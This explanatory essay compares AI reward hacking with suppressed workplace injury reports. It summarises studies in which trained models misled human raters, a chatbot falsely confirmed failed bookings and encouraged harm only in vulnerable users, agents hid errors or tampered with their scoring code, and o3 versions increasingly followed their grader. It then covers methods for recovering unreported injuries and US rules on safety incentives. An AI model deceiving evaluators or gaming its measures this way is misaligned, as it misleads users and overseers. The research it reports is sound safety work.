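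| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, judgements from the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to try.

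The raters weren't careless. They earned twice as much for judging an answer correctly as for misjudging it, and they spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward in a control experiment, correctness improved and people approved wrong outputs far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

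The time limits probably made the raters easier to mislead, since three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The programming result also rests on only ten evaluators and a reward that the researchers designed to imitate them. Even so, it is good evidence that approval can rise because raters make mistakes, just as recorded injuries can fall because workers don't report them.

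*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a more direct signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give a chatbot. The researchers used a second language model to play the users, and repeatedly trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

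Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped giving false confirmations but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Similarly, if a safety department forbade its assistant to delete log entries, the assistant might start recommending a more tedious reporting form.

In another task, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encouraged the behaviour only in them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model. By analogy, an assistant trained across many crews could discourage only the workers who fear for their jobs from reporting injuries, and its average advice would still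 look fine.

The experiment shows that a system can learn through training to identify vulnerable users if they exist. It does not measure how common they are, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' traits and decided what those users would reward. The researchers also point out that a system usually has little information about the paid annotators who will rate it, which makes them harder to target than users.

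A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*. The new model was too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits it focused too much on short-term feedback.

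OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation. Its trials of new models with small groups of users also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A trial that uses the same measure as the reward can miss the problem, just as a held-out injury log can't reveal unreported injuries.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same combination of higher ratings and worse answers in a controlled comparison. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In one of its benchmarks, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements).

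### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Someone who judges a safety assistant by the injury log can't see unreported injuries, unlike Wen's raters, who had all the information they needed and lacked only time. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF under the assumption that evaluators see only some of the events, form a belief about the rest, and choose the output with the higher expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluators.

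Suppose an evaluator sees an empty injury log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant suppressed ten reports and a 90% chance that nobody got hurt. The evaluator expects one injury. An assistant that fixed hazards and left an honest log with three injuries would look worse. The empty log would look worse than the honest one only if the evaluator thought the chance of suppression was above 30%.

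Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the system appears to perform better by making evaluators overestimate it more. Overly suspicious evaluators cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real performance to avoid being underrated. An assistant whose evaluator distrusted every short log might spend its time documenting minor safety checks instead of fixing a conveyor belt.

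"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) examines RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens. It proves that if the resulting system performs worse than the truly best one, then by comparison it must lead evaluators to overestimate its performance more, sacrifice performance so that they underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that the truly best system would not also have looked best. In simple simulated software installations where the AI system could hide error messages, it did so when the evaluator was too trusting, as predicted.

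A reward model could correct for what evaluators can't see if its developers knew what the evaluators believed. In three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction led to the best action, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. In other cases no correction is possible, because evaluators with the same beliefs but different values would make the same choices. Separating r, the true injury probability, from s using the log alone presents the same difficulty.

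*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the correction by proposing to treat each rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed the system had done, rather than what it actually did. But it concedes that modeling those beliefs precisely is unrealistic. The beliefs are also easy to shift. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) changed people's stated preferences by priming their beliefs about what the AI system could do.

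### Catching a tampered measurement

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a detector can tell real successes from faked ones when every measurement looks good. One of its four datasets consists of short programs that may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. A program can fake all three, for example by leaving a hard rock and rewriting the other two checks.

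The detectors were given the truth only for simple cases without tampering. They then judged harder cases, for which they had seen only the measurements. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. One of the better methods checked for inconsistent measurements, much as an auditor might compare the log with clinic visits. The more elaborate methods did worse than the baselines on the dataset closest to a realistic problem, which was about whether programs work correctly.

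Roger and colleagues created the faked cases themselves and didn't train an AI system to tamper, so they didn't test their detectors against a system that was learning to evade them.

More recent tests give AI agents a chance to tamper. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) sets agents machine learning tasks in which they may be able to edit the code that scores them, then compares the score the agent sees with one calculated from a clean copy of that code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the software that runs them. Later versions inherit these changes, so one corrupted measurement can affect them all. Similarly, an assistant that altered the company's definition of a recordable injury could distort later years' data.

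A penalty for tampering helps only if, on average, it outweighs the gain. In the safety example, discouraging reports is worth 1.6 points, so if a monitor catches it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 16 points. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, adds that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, which would raise the required penalty.

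### Systems that follow the grader

A system may also learn a more general habit of doing whatever its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. This habit is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

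Two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership valued finishing the task. Both copies then did coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. If the copies behaved differently, the cause was probably what they had learned about the grader.

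The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

None of these versions had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The trend also varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One attempt with a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL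 Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

The newest models may also behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The risk with a safety assistant is that it gives good advice during a pilot in which the company surveys workers about their injuries, and different advice once the injury log is the only measure.

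### Where the comparison breaks down

Anonymous surveys are better at recovering missing injuries than misjudged answers. A worker who hides a strained back knows about it and can still mention it in a survey, but a rater who has accepted a false argument would repeat the mistake.

The difference would shrink if a safety assistant persuaded workers that their pain had nothing to do with work, because they would then honestly tell a survey that they had no work injuries. A survey would still identify these workers if it asked about pain and left someone else to judge the cause.

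Ratings may also have no true value to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. In their data, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Whether a wrist is broken doesn't depend on what anyone reports, but whether work caused a sore back can be nearly as uncertain as an opinion.

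The AI experiments also don't settle whether bonuses suppress injury reports. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and training strengthens those that score well, but a worker deciding whether to report an injury considers more than a prize.

### When a workplace model crosses over

The most important difference is that a plain risk model has no training pressure to lower the injury count, because it learns from records that already exist. A forecast that frightened managers into discouraging reports would change next year's log but would not reduce the model's error on last year's.

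Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliable this protection is. They gave a simple predictor two random numbers to forecast, both zero on average. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it made the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, the predictor did not learn to exploit this and settled on forecasting zero for both.

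The researchers then trained many predictors side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. In large groups, the predictors often began to sacrifice present accuracy to make the future easier to predict. The measure of success hadn't changed, but selection acted on results that included the predictors' own influence, so it favoured those whose influence happened to improve their results. Moving predictors between environments, so that they didn't benefit from their own changes, largely solved the problem in these small tests but not in a simulated news service.

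A company can apply the same kind of selection when it buys software. Suppose it tries three risk models at similar sites, each with 10 true injuries and s = 0.8 at the start. The first model has no effect, and its site records 8 injuries. The second leads managers to fix hazards, and its site records 5.6. The third produces alarming scores that lead managers to discourage reports, and its site records 4. If the company buys the model whose site recorded the fewest injuries, it will choose the third, even if no developer trained a model to lower the count.

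A safety department can produce the same effect by adjusting a model's warning thresholds every few months and keeping whichever settings precede the fewest recorded injuries. A contract that pays the vendor for each percentage point off the injury rate also has this effect, because it gives the vendor a reason to tune the model this way. Choosing the model with the lowest forecast error isn't safe either, because that model may be one that discourages reports.

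Johnson and colleagues built a causal forest to choose inspection sites. If inspections made some employers hide injuries, the model would count the missing records as a benefit and rank those employers near the top. Nobody trained it to discourage reporting, and it does no harm when run on past data. But a regulator that followed its rankings, retrained it on the results and repeated the process would reward underreporting wherever inspections caused it.

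The important number is the one people use to choose between versions of a model or between its recommendations. If the company in the software trial had compared the three sites by an independent injury count, it would have found 10, 7 and 10 injuries and bought the model that led managers to fix hazards.

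## Recovering the missing injuries and protecting the reports

A company that wants an independent injury count can estimate one from existing records or collect new information from its workers and sites. Estimating is cheaper, but every method relies on an assumption about the injuries missing from the log. New information is more trustworthy, but the company may have to give up some planned uses of its risk model to get it.

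### Counting with two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. *Capture-recapture* applies the same reasoning to two overlapping lists of injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's log contains 60 injuries, its compensation claims contain 50, and 30 injuries appear in both. The log therefore includes 60% of the injuries that led to a claim. If it includes 60% of the other injuries too, then the total is

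log × claims ÷ both = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different injuries, so 20 are in neither.

This works only if injuries with a claim are no more likely than others to be in the log. The same injuries tend to reach both lists, because an injury the worker tells nobody about appears in neither, and one clerk may fill in both sets of forms. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too low. Researchers usually express the strength of the link as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a logged injury has a claim divided by the odds that an unlogged one does. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent.

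| Odds ratio | Injuries in neither list | Total injuries | Share in the log |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 33% |

All three rows fit the two lists perfectly, so choosing between them takes a third source or a guess.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method to six US states. They matched individual cases in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which relies on employers' logs, to paid compensation claims from 1998 to 2001. They kept only injuries with enough lost time to qualify for both.

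| State | Share in claims, if independent | Share in claims, odds ratio 5 | Share in survey, if independent | Share in survey, odds ratio 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Washington | 93% | 84% | 55% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 85% | 76% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 61% | 56% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 45% | 51% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 52% | 68% | 53% |

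If the lists were independent, the survey missed almost 340,000 of these injuries, the claims missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. If the lists were positively associated, with an odds ratio of 5, the survey missed more than 610,000. No single correction could fix the data for every state, because the gaps differ. Washington's claims were nearly complete while its survey missed almost half of the injuries, and in Minnesota the two sources were about equally incomplete. Boden and Ozonoff had not expected the survey's completeness to vary so much, since it uses the same rules everywhere. They warn against applying their figures to the whole country.

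Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If misspelt names hid five of the 30 matches in the invented example, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 120.

A second list is more useful if its reports don't pass through the employer. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) uses such a list from Sweden. Swedish employers must report injuries to a national register, but workers can also report them directly to an insurer owned jointly by unions and employers' organisations. Together, the two sources contained 82,949 distinct injuries for 2013, of which 31,189 were in both.

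Among injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, the register contained an estimated 62% of those to workers with precarious jobs (insecure, badly paid or both) and 72% of those to workers with secure jobs. It contained 79% of injuries that put someone in hospital, across all workers. A modeller could use these estimates of s(x) to weight each recorded injury. They don't cover the self-employed or firms with fewer than ten employees, which the researchers had to leave out.

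Capture-recapture is weakest when workers tell nobody about their injuries, which is what critics of bonuses fear. Suppose that the company with 100 injuries introduces a bonus, and half of the injured workers who would have appeared in either list now tell nobody. The log falls to 30 injuries, the claims to 25 and the overlap to 15. The estimated total is then 50, and the log still appears to contain 60% of injuries, so the bonus seems to have halved the number of injuries without affecting reporting. Linking the log to claims can't find injuries that workers kept to themselves, although it can find some that an employer left out.

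### Injuries that are hard to hide

Another approach is to estimate minor injuries from severe ones (amputations, hospital admissions and deaths). Suppose that sites with carefully checked logs have ten minor injuries for every severe one. A site that recorded six severe injuries and 20 minor ones would have had about 60 minor injuries, so s for minor injuries would be about a third. This assumes that all severe injuries are on record and that the ten-to-one ratio holds at every site.

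Employers often fail to report serious injuries. Since 2015, employers in Michigan have had to tell the state safety regulator within 24 hours when a work injury puts someone in hospital overnight. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared these reports with records from the state's 134 hospitals for 2016 to 2018. The study identified 2,887 workers hospitalized for work injuries, of whom employers had reported 1,260, or 43.6%. Small firms complied least often.

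Even 43.6% probably overstates the share of cases that employers reported. Hospitals reported 2,238 of the workers, and employers reported only 611 (27%) of those. If the two sources were independent, capture-recapture would put the true total at about 4,600. Some employers may have logged an admission without knowing that they also had to notify the regulator, so these gaps don't measure concealment, but they are a reason modellers should take severe injuries from hospital records where possible. The Department of Labor's inspector general reported that a former head of OSHA had likewise estimated that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported under the federal version of the rule (DOL OIG, 2018).

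Deaths are easier to count than nonfatal injuries. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* found that, in Norway, a capture-recapture estimate from two registers agreed with the number of deaths in four registers combined, although individual registers had missed some. But most companies have too few deaths to learn anything from them.

The second condition, a steady ratio of minor to severe injuries, is harder to defend. John Mendeloff and Wayne Gray, writing for CDC, compared construction in 24 states from 1996 to 2014 and found a correlation of −0.37 between death rates and recorded rates of injuries with lost or restricted work. Georgia's recorded rate was half of Wisconsin's, while its death rate was 2.5 times as high. If the ratio of deaths to other injuries were the same in both states, Georgia's employers would have recorded only a fifth as large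 a share of their injuries as Wisconsin's did, but nobody has checked that ratio, so it is weak support for such a large difference.

Mendeloff and Gray argue that different causes don't explain the negative correlation between deaths and lesser injuries. They reason that unrelated causes would produce a correlation near zero, and they find the same negative correlation among specialist trade contractors alone. This is a good argument that reporting differs between states, but it doesn't show by how much.

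Injuries that are hard to hide can at least show when a ranking is suspect. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines, but more recorded injuries overall. Morantz thinks union and non-union mines report injuries differently. A model trained on all recorded injuries would tend to rate the union mines as more dangerous, but a safety department that also looked at deaths would have reason to doubt that rating.

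### Borrowing information from similar places

Positive-unlabelled methods can estimate s(x) from a single list, but only with an extra assumption, such as a group that is almost certain to be injured or a feature that affects only reporting. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) instead uses geography to correct residents' reports of flooded streets in New York. If residents report no flood in one neighbourhood but report floods everywhere around it, that neighbourhood probably flooded too.

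Their model gives each census tract a hidden state, flooded or not, and makes adjacent tracts likely to share it. A flooded tract then produces a report with a probability that depends on its residents' income, education, race, age and home ownership, and on its population. A tract that didn't flood never produces one. In symbols, the chance that tract i flooded, given its neighbours, is

P(flood in i) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

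Here S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones, θ₀ sets how common floods are, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15.

Suppose θ₀ is zero and all six of a tract's neighbours flooded. The chance that the tract flooded is then 86% before anyone looks at its reports. If it sends no report, the chance falls to 38% for a tract that reports 90% of its floods, but only to 81% for one that reports 30%. A city that knew the reporting rates would send its inspectors to the tract that reports 30%.

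Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm and tested how well it predicted which other tracts would report later. The scores below are AUCs, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Model | Predicting later reports of real floods | Finding unreported floods in simulations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reporting rate varies with residents | 0.680 | 0.642 |
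| Same reporting rate everywhere | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Standard spatial model (Gaussian process) | 0.629 | 0.501 |

With real reports, the two models that allow for missing reports outperformed the other two, but their performance was indistinguishable from each other's. Inspectors would still go to different places depending on which of the two was used. The version with varying reporting rates allocated inspections more in line with the city's population, and it estimated that average reporting rates were 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents. The evidence that this version finds more of the real floods comes from simulations, in which the researchers generated the floods and reports from the same kind of model that they then fitted. They had no record of true floods to check against, and later reports omit unreported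 floods just as a held-out injury log omits unreported injuries.

In a company, the neighbours could be sites that do the same work with the same machines. If ten warehouses use the same type of conveyor and nine record crushed fingers while the tenth records none, the tenth is worth visiting. The method would fail if all the sites underreported the hazard. For example, if a regional manager discouraged reports at all ten warehouses, they would look equally safe.

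Wu and colleagues correct counts using almost the opposite assumption, that similar places report alike and that the true counts follow from known features such as population. That would suit the company with the regional manager better. However, their proof that the answer is unique requires leaving the usual constant term out of the formula for the true counts. With that term included, doubling every true count and halving every reporting rate would fit the data equally well. The estimated overall level of reporting therefore depends on a technical choice that few safety managers would think to question.

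### Ranges instead of estimates

A company that can't estimate s may still be able to give a plausible range for it. Suppose s is between 0.3 and 0.8 at every site, and three sites, each with 100 workers, record 3, 4 and 12 injuries in an average year.

| Recorded injuries | Fewest true injuries (s = 0.8) | Most true injuries (s = 0.3) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 15 | 40 |

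The third site is the most dangerous whatever the exact values of s. The first two could be in either order, so any ranking a model gives them is arbitrary. In general, a ranking of two sites is reliable only if the ratio of their records exceeds the ratio of the highest plausible s to the lowest, here about 2.7.

Ranges also prevent the common mistake of assuming that a site with a clean log had no injuries. Dividing zero by any value of s gives zero, but a site that averages three recorded injuries a year still has about a 5% chance of recording none. If s is 0.3, an average of three recorded injuries corresponds to an average of ten true injuries. A year without records is therefore compatible with as many true injuries as the first site could have.

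This method's weakness is that someone has to choose the range. A range wide enough to be safe may leave most sites unranked, and a narrow one brings back the original problem. A company can justify a narrower range only by measuring reporting at some of its sites.

### Random audits and anonymous surveys

An audit of randomly chosen sites can provide that measurement. Random selection also prevents the feedback loop in which audits of high-scoring sites raise their scores further. The company can use the results to estimate s for different kinds of site. It can also keep some of the results out of training and use them to test the model on labels that are more complete than the log.

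Estimating s takes a manageable number of audits. To get within about ten percentage points, auditors have to find roughly 100 true injuries and check how many are in the log. At five injuries per site, that means auditing 20 sites, or more if reporting habits vary a lot between them. Estimating s separately for every job and shift would take far more audits.

Auditors must look for injuries that nobody wrote down, and private interviews and clinic records help them do this. If auditors only compare the log with the company's other files, they will miss the worker who hid a sprained wrist after hearing that the site had a high score. Choosing sites by lottery keeps the score from influencing which sites are audited, but the score may still have influenced what workers at those sites reported. An audit can also improve reporting at a site for some time, so its result describes the months before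 the visit better than the months after it.

Finding a missing report can also prevent another injury. Michigan's inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces where someone had been hurt badly enough to go to hospital. Reilly and colleagues report that the employer had still not corrected the hazard at 53% of them.

An anonymous survey finds injuries that appear in no file, and it costs less than an audit. But workers may not believe it is anonymous, and the people who answer may be those with the most to complain about. It also can't supply training labels for individual workers, because nobody can match an anonymous answer to a row in the table. It is suited to estimating s for a crew or a site.

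Ordinary reports can also omit the worker's identity. *Systematic Violence Monitoring to Reduce Underreporting* examined 400 reports of violence against staff at two hospitals from 2016 to 2020, and 40% didn't identify the worker. The recorded rate rose at one hospital and fell at the other. The researchers compared the number of reports with the number they expected and concluded that underreporting had fallen at the first hospital and risen at the second. That conclusion depends on the expected number being accurate, so a staff survey would be useful for checking it.

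### Keeping the score away from pay

The most direct way to protect reports is to make sure nobody loses anything when an injury is reported. A company can use its risk scores to choose repairs but not to decide bonuses, discipline or contract awards. The drawback is that pressure on managers may prevent some injuries that repairs alone would not. The invented figures below illustrate what the company would give up.

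| Use of the score | True injuries | Reporting probability s | Recorded injuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Choosing repairs | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Choosing repairs and setting managers' bonuses | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Adding the bonuses prevents one more injury. But the company would see recorded injuries fall by 45% and credit the bonuses with far more than they achieved. It would also miss half of the remaining injuries, some of which point to hazards it could have fixed. A better compromise is to pay managers for things that underreporting can't improve, such as repairing reported hazards on time or passing unannounced safety checks.

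Customers who stopped choosing contractors by injury rate would lose little information about safety and would remove one motive for hiding injuries. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) compares a contractor that had seven recordable injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in six million. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8 per 200,000 hours, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.69 to 2.95 and from 0.54 to 1.19, and the paper concludes that the two records are statistically indistinguishable.

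Aviation protects reports by sending them to an organization that can't punish the people who report. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. An employer could similarly let an outside body collect reports of near misses and minor pain. But people choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens. Injured workers who want compensation also have to give their names eventually.

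A company that goes further and rewards reports should expect its injury figures to get worse. If s rises from 0.4 to 0.8, recorded injuries double although nobody is in more danger, and a model trained on both periods will treat the change as new risk. Sites that join the scheme first will look the most dangerous. Rewards also attract trivial or invented reports, so they work better for hazards, which someone can inspect, than for injuries such as back pain, which are hard to verify.

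### What US rules allow

In May 2016, OSHA published a rule that forbids employers to retaliate against employees for reporting work-related injuries or illnesses. The rule's text doesn't mention bonuses. The preamble suggested that incentive programmes were generally suspect because they might encourage workers to keep quiet or pressure one another, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018). Littler, another firm that advises employers, says the preamble and later guidance caused considerable confusion.

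OSHA changed its position in October 2018. In a memorandum to its regional administrators, Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, wrote that the rule prohibits neither incentive programmes nor drug tests after an incident. Rewards for reporting hazards or near misses are always allowed. An employer may also withhold a prize or bonus because of a reported injury, or judge managers by their unit's lack of injuries, if it has taken adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly if the reward is large. Stille suggests three further safeguards:

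- rewards for pointing out unsafe conditions
- training on the right to report
- a way to measure accurately how willing employees are to report injuries

An employer that uses drug tests to investigate an incident should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only the people who reported injuries.

Supporters of the 2016 position argue that losing a bonus for reporting an injury feels like a penalty, whatever the employer intended. Supporters of the 2018 position reply that many employers adopt these programmes to make work safer, and that a rule against retaliation should apply to employers who punish people for reporting. Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification* (2018) reports that the incentive industry welcomed the change. The research on bonuses is too thin to justify a general ban or much confidence in the safeguards, and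 Stille cites no evidence that the safeguards offset the effect of a large reward. The third safeguard matters most because it would show whether the other two work.

OSHA has been stricter in a voluntary programme that exempts model employers from routine inspections. GAO noted in 2012 that the programme barred these employers from having rate-based incentives. But GAO also reports that OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which grant such exemptions, require members to keep their injury rates below an industry average. OSHA was in effect rewarding employers for low injury rates, though it didn't want them to reward their workers on the same basis.

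The 2018 memorandum still appears to be in force at the end of 2026, and OSHA's whistleblower site carried it as of August. OSHA has proposed to repeal or loosen many other requirements, but those proposals were not final in June, when Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) advised employers to keep complying with existing standards. One proposal affects model builders. Safety+Health's *In deregulation push, OSHA publishes one final rule and 25 proposed rules* reports that OSHA wants to abandon its plan to add a separate column for musculoskeletal disorders to the injury log. The column would have made strains, which are among the easiest injuries to hide, easier to track.

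The memorandum doesn't mention risk models, but its reasoning suggests that an employer that cut a bonus because a reported injury raised a site's risk score would need the same precautions as one that cut it because of the injury itself.

### A test before and after launch

A company can check whether its model is suppressing reports without running a full randomised trial. Before anyone at the sites hears of the model, it should record the following:

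- injuries and hours worked at each site for several years, divided into minor and severe, with the severe ones taken from hospital or claims records where possible
- the results of an anonymous survey on injuries and reporting
- the dates of any changes to bonuses, discipline, clinics or light-duty work
- who will see the scores and what will happen to a site with a high one
- the same information for similar sites that won't get the model

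If recorded minor injuries fall after the model is launched but severe ones stay roughly level, workers and managers may be reporting fewer of the minor injuries that happen. Suppose that minor injuries at the sites with the model fall from 400 a year to 240, and severe ones from 40 to 38, a fall of 5%. If severe injuries are a fair guide to danger, minor injuries should also have fallen by 5%, to 380. The 240 recorded are 37% fewer than that.

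Chance could still explain this, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.63 runs from about 0.39 to 1.01. Even with 440 injuries in the first year, the interval just includes 1, which would mean no change. At a single site with two or three severe injuries a year, the comparison is useless. The company should pool the data from its sites. It should also calculate the same ratio for the sites without the model, because a new clinic or a change in the law could affect both groups.

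The same pattern can appear when reporting is honest. The model may have led the company to buy better gloves, which prevent cuts but not falls from a roof. A new on-site clinic may treat more strains with first aid alone, so fewer of them belong in the log. Severe injuries may also have different causes from minor ones. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between recordable injury rates and deaths in 17 years of construction data. The Finnish farmers' claims diverged in a similar way, and the researchers still thought that prevention accounted for part of the decline.

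Recorded minor and severe injuries can fall together because the work has become safer or because fear keeps even broken fingers out of the records. A matching decline therefore doesn't prove that reporting is honest, which is a reason to use hospital records for the severe cases.

Repeating the survey after launch can settle most of these doubts. If workers describe as many minor injuries as before but say they report fewer of them, the company should remove whatever consequence of the score is discouraging them from reporting. It should also keep the affected months out of the training data until it has estimated s for them.
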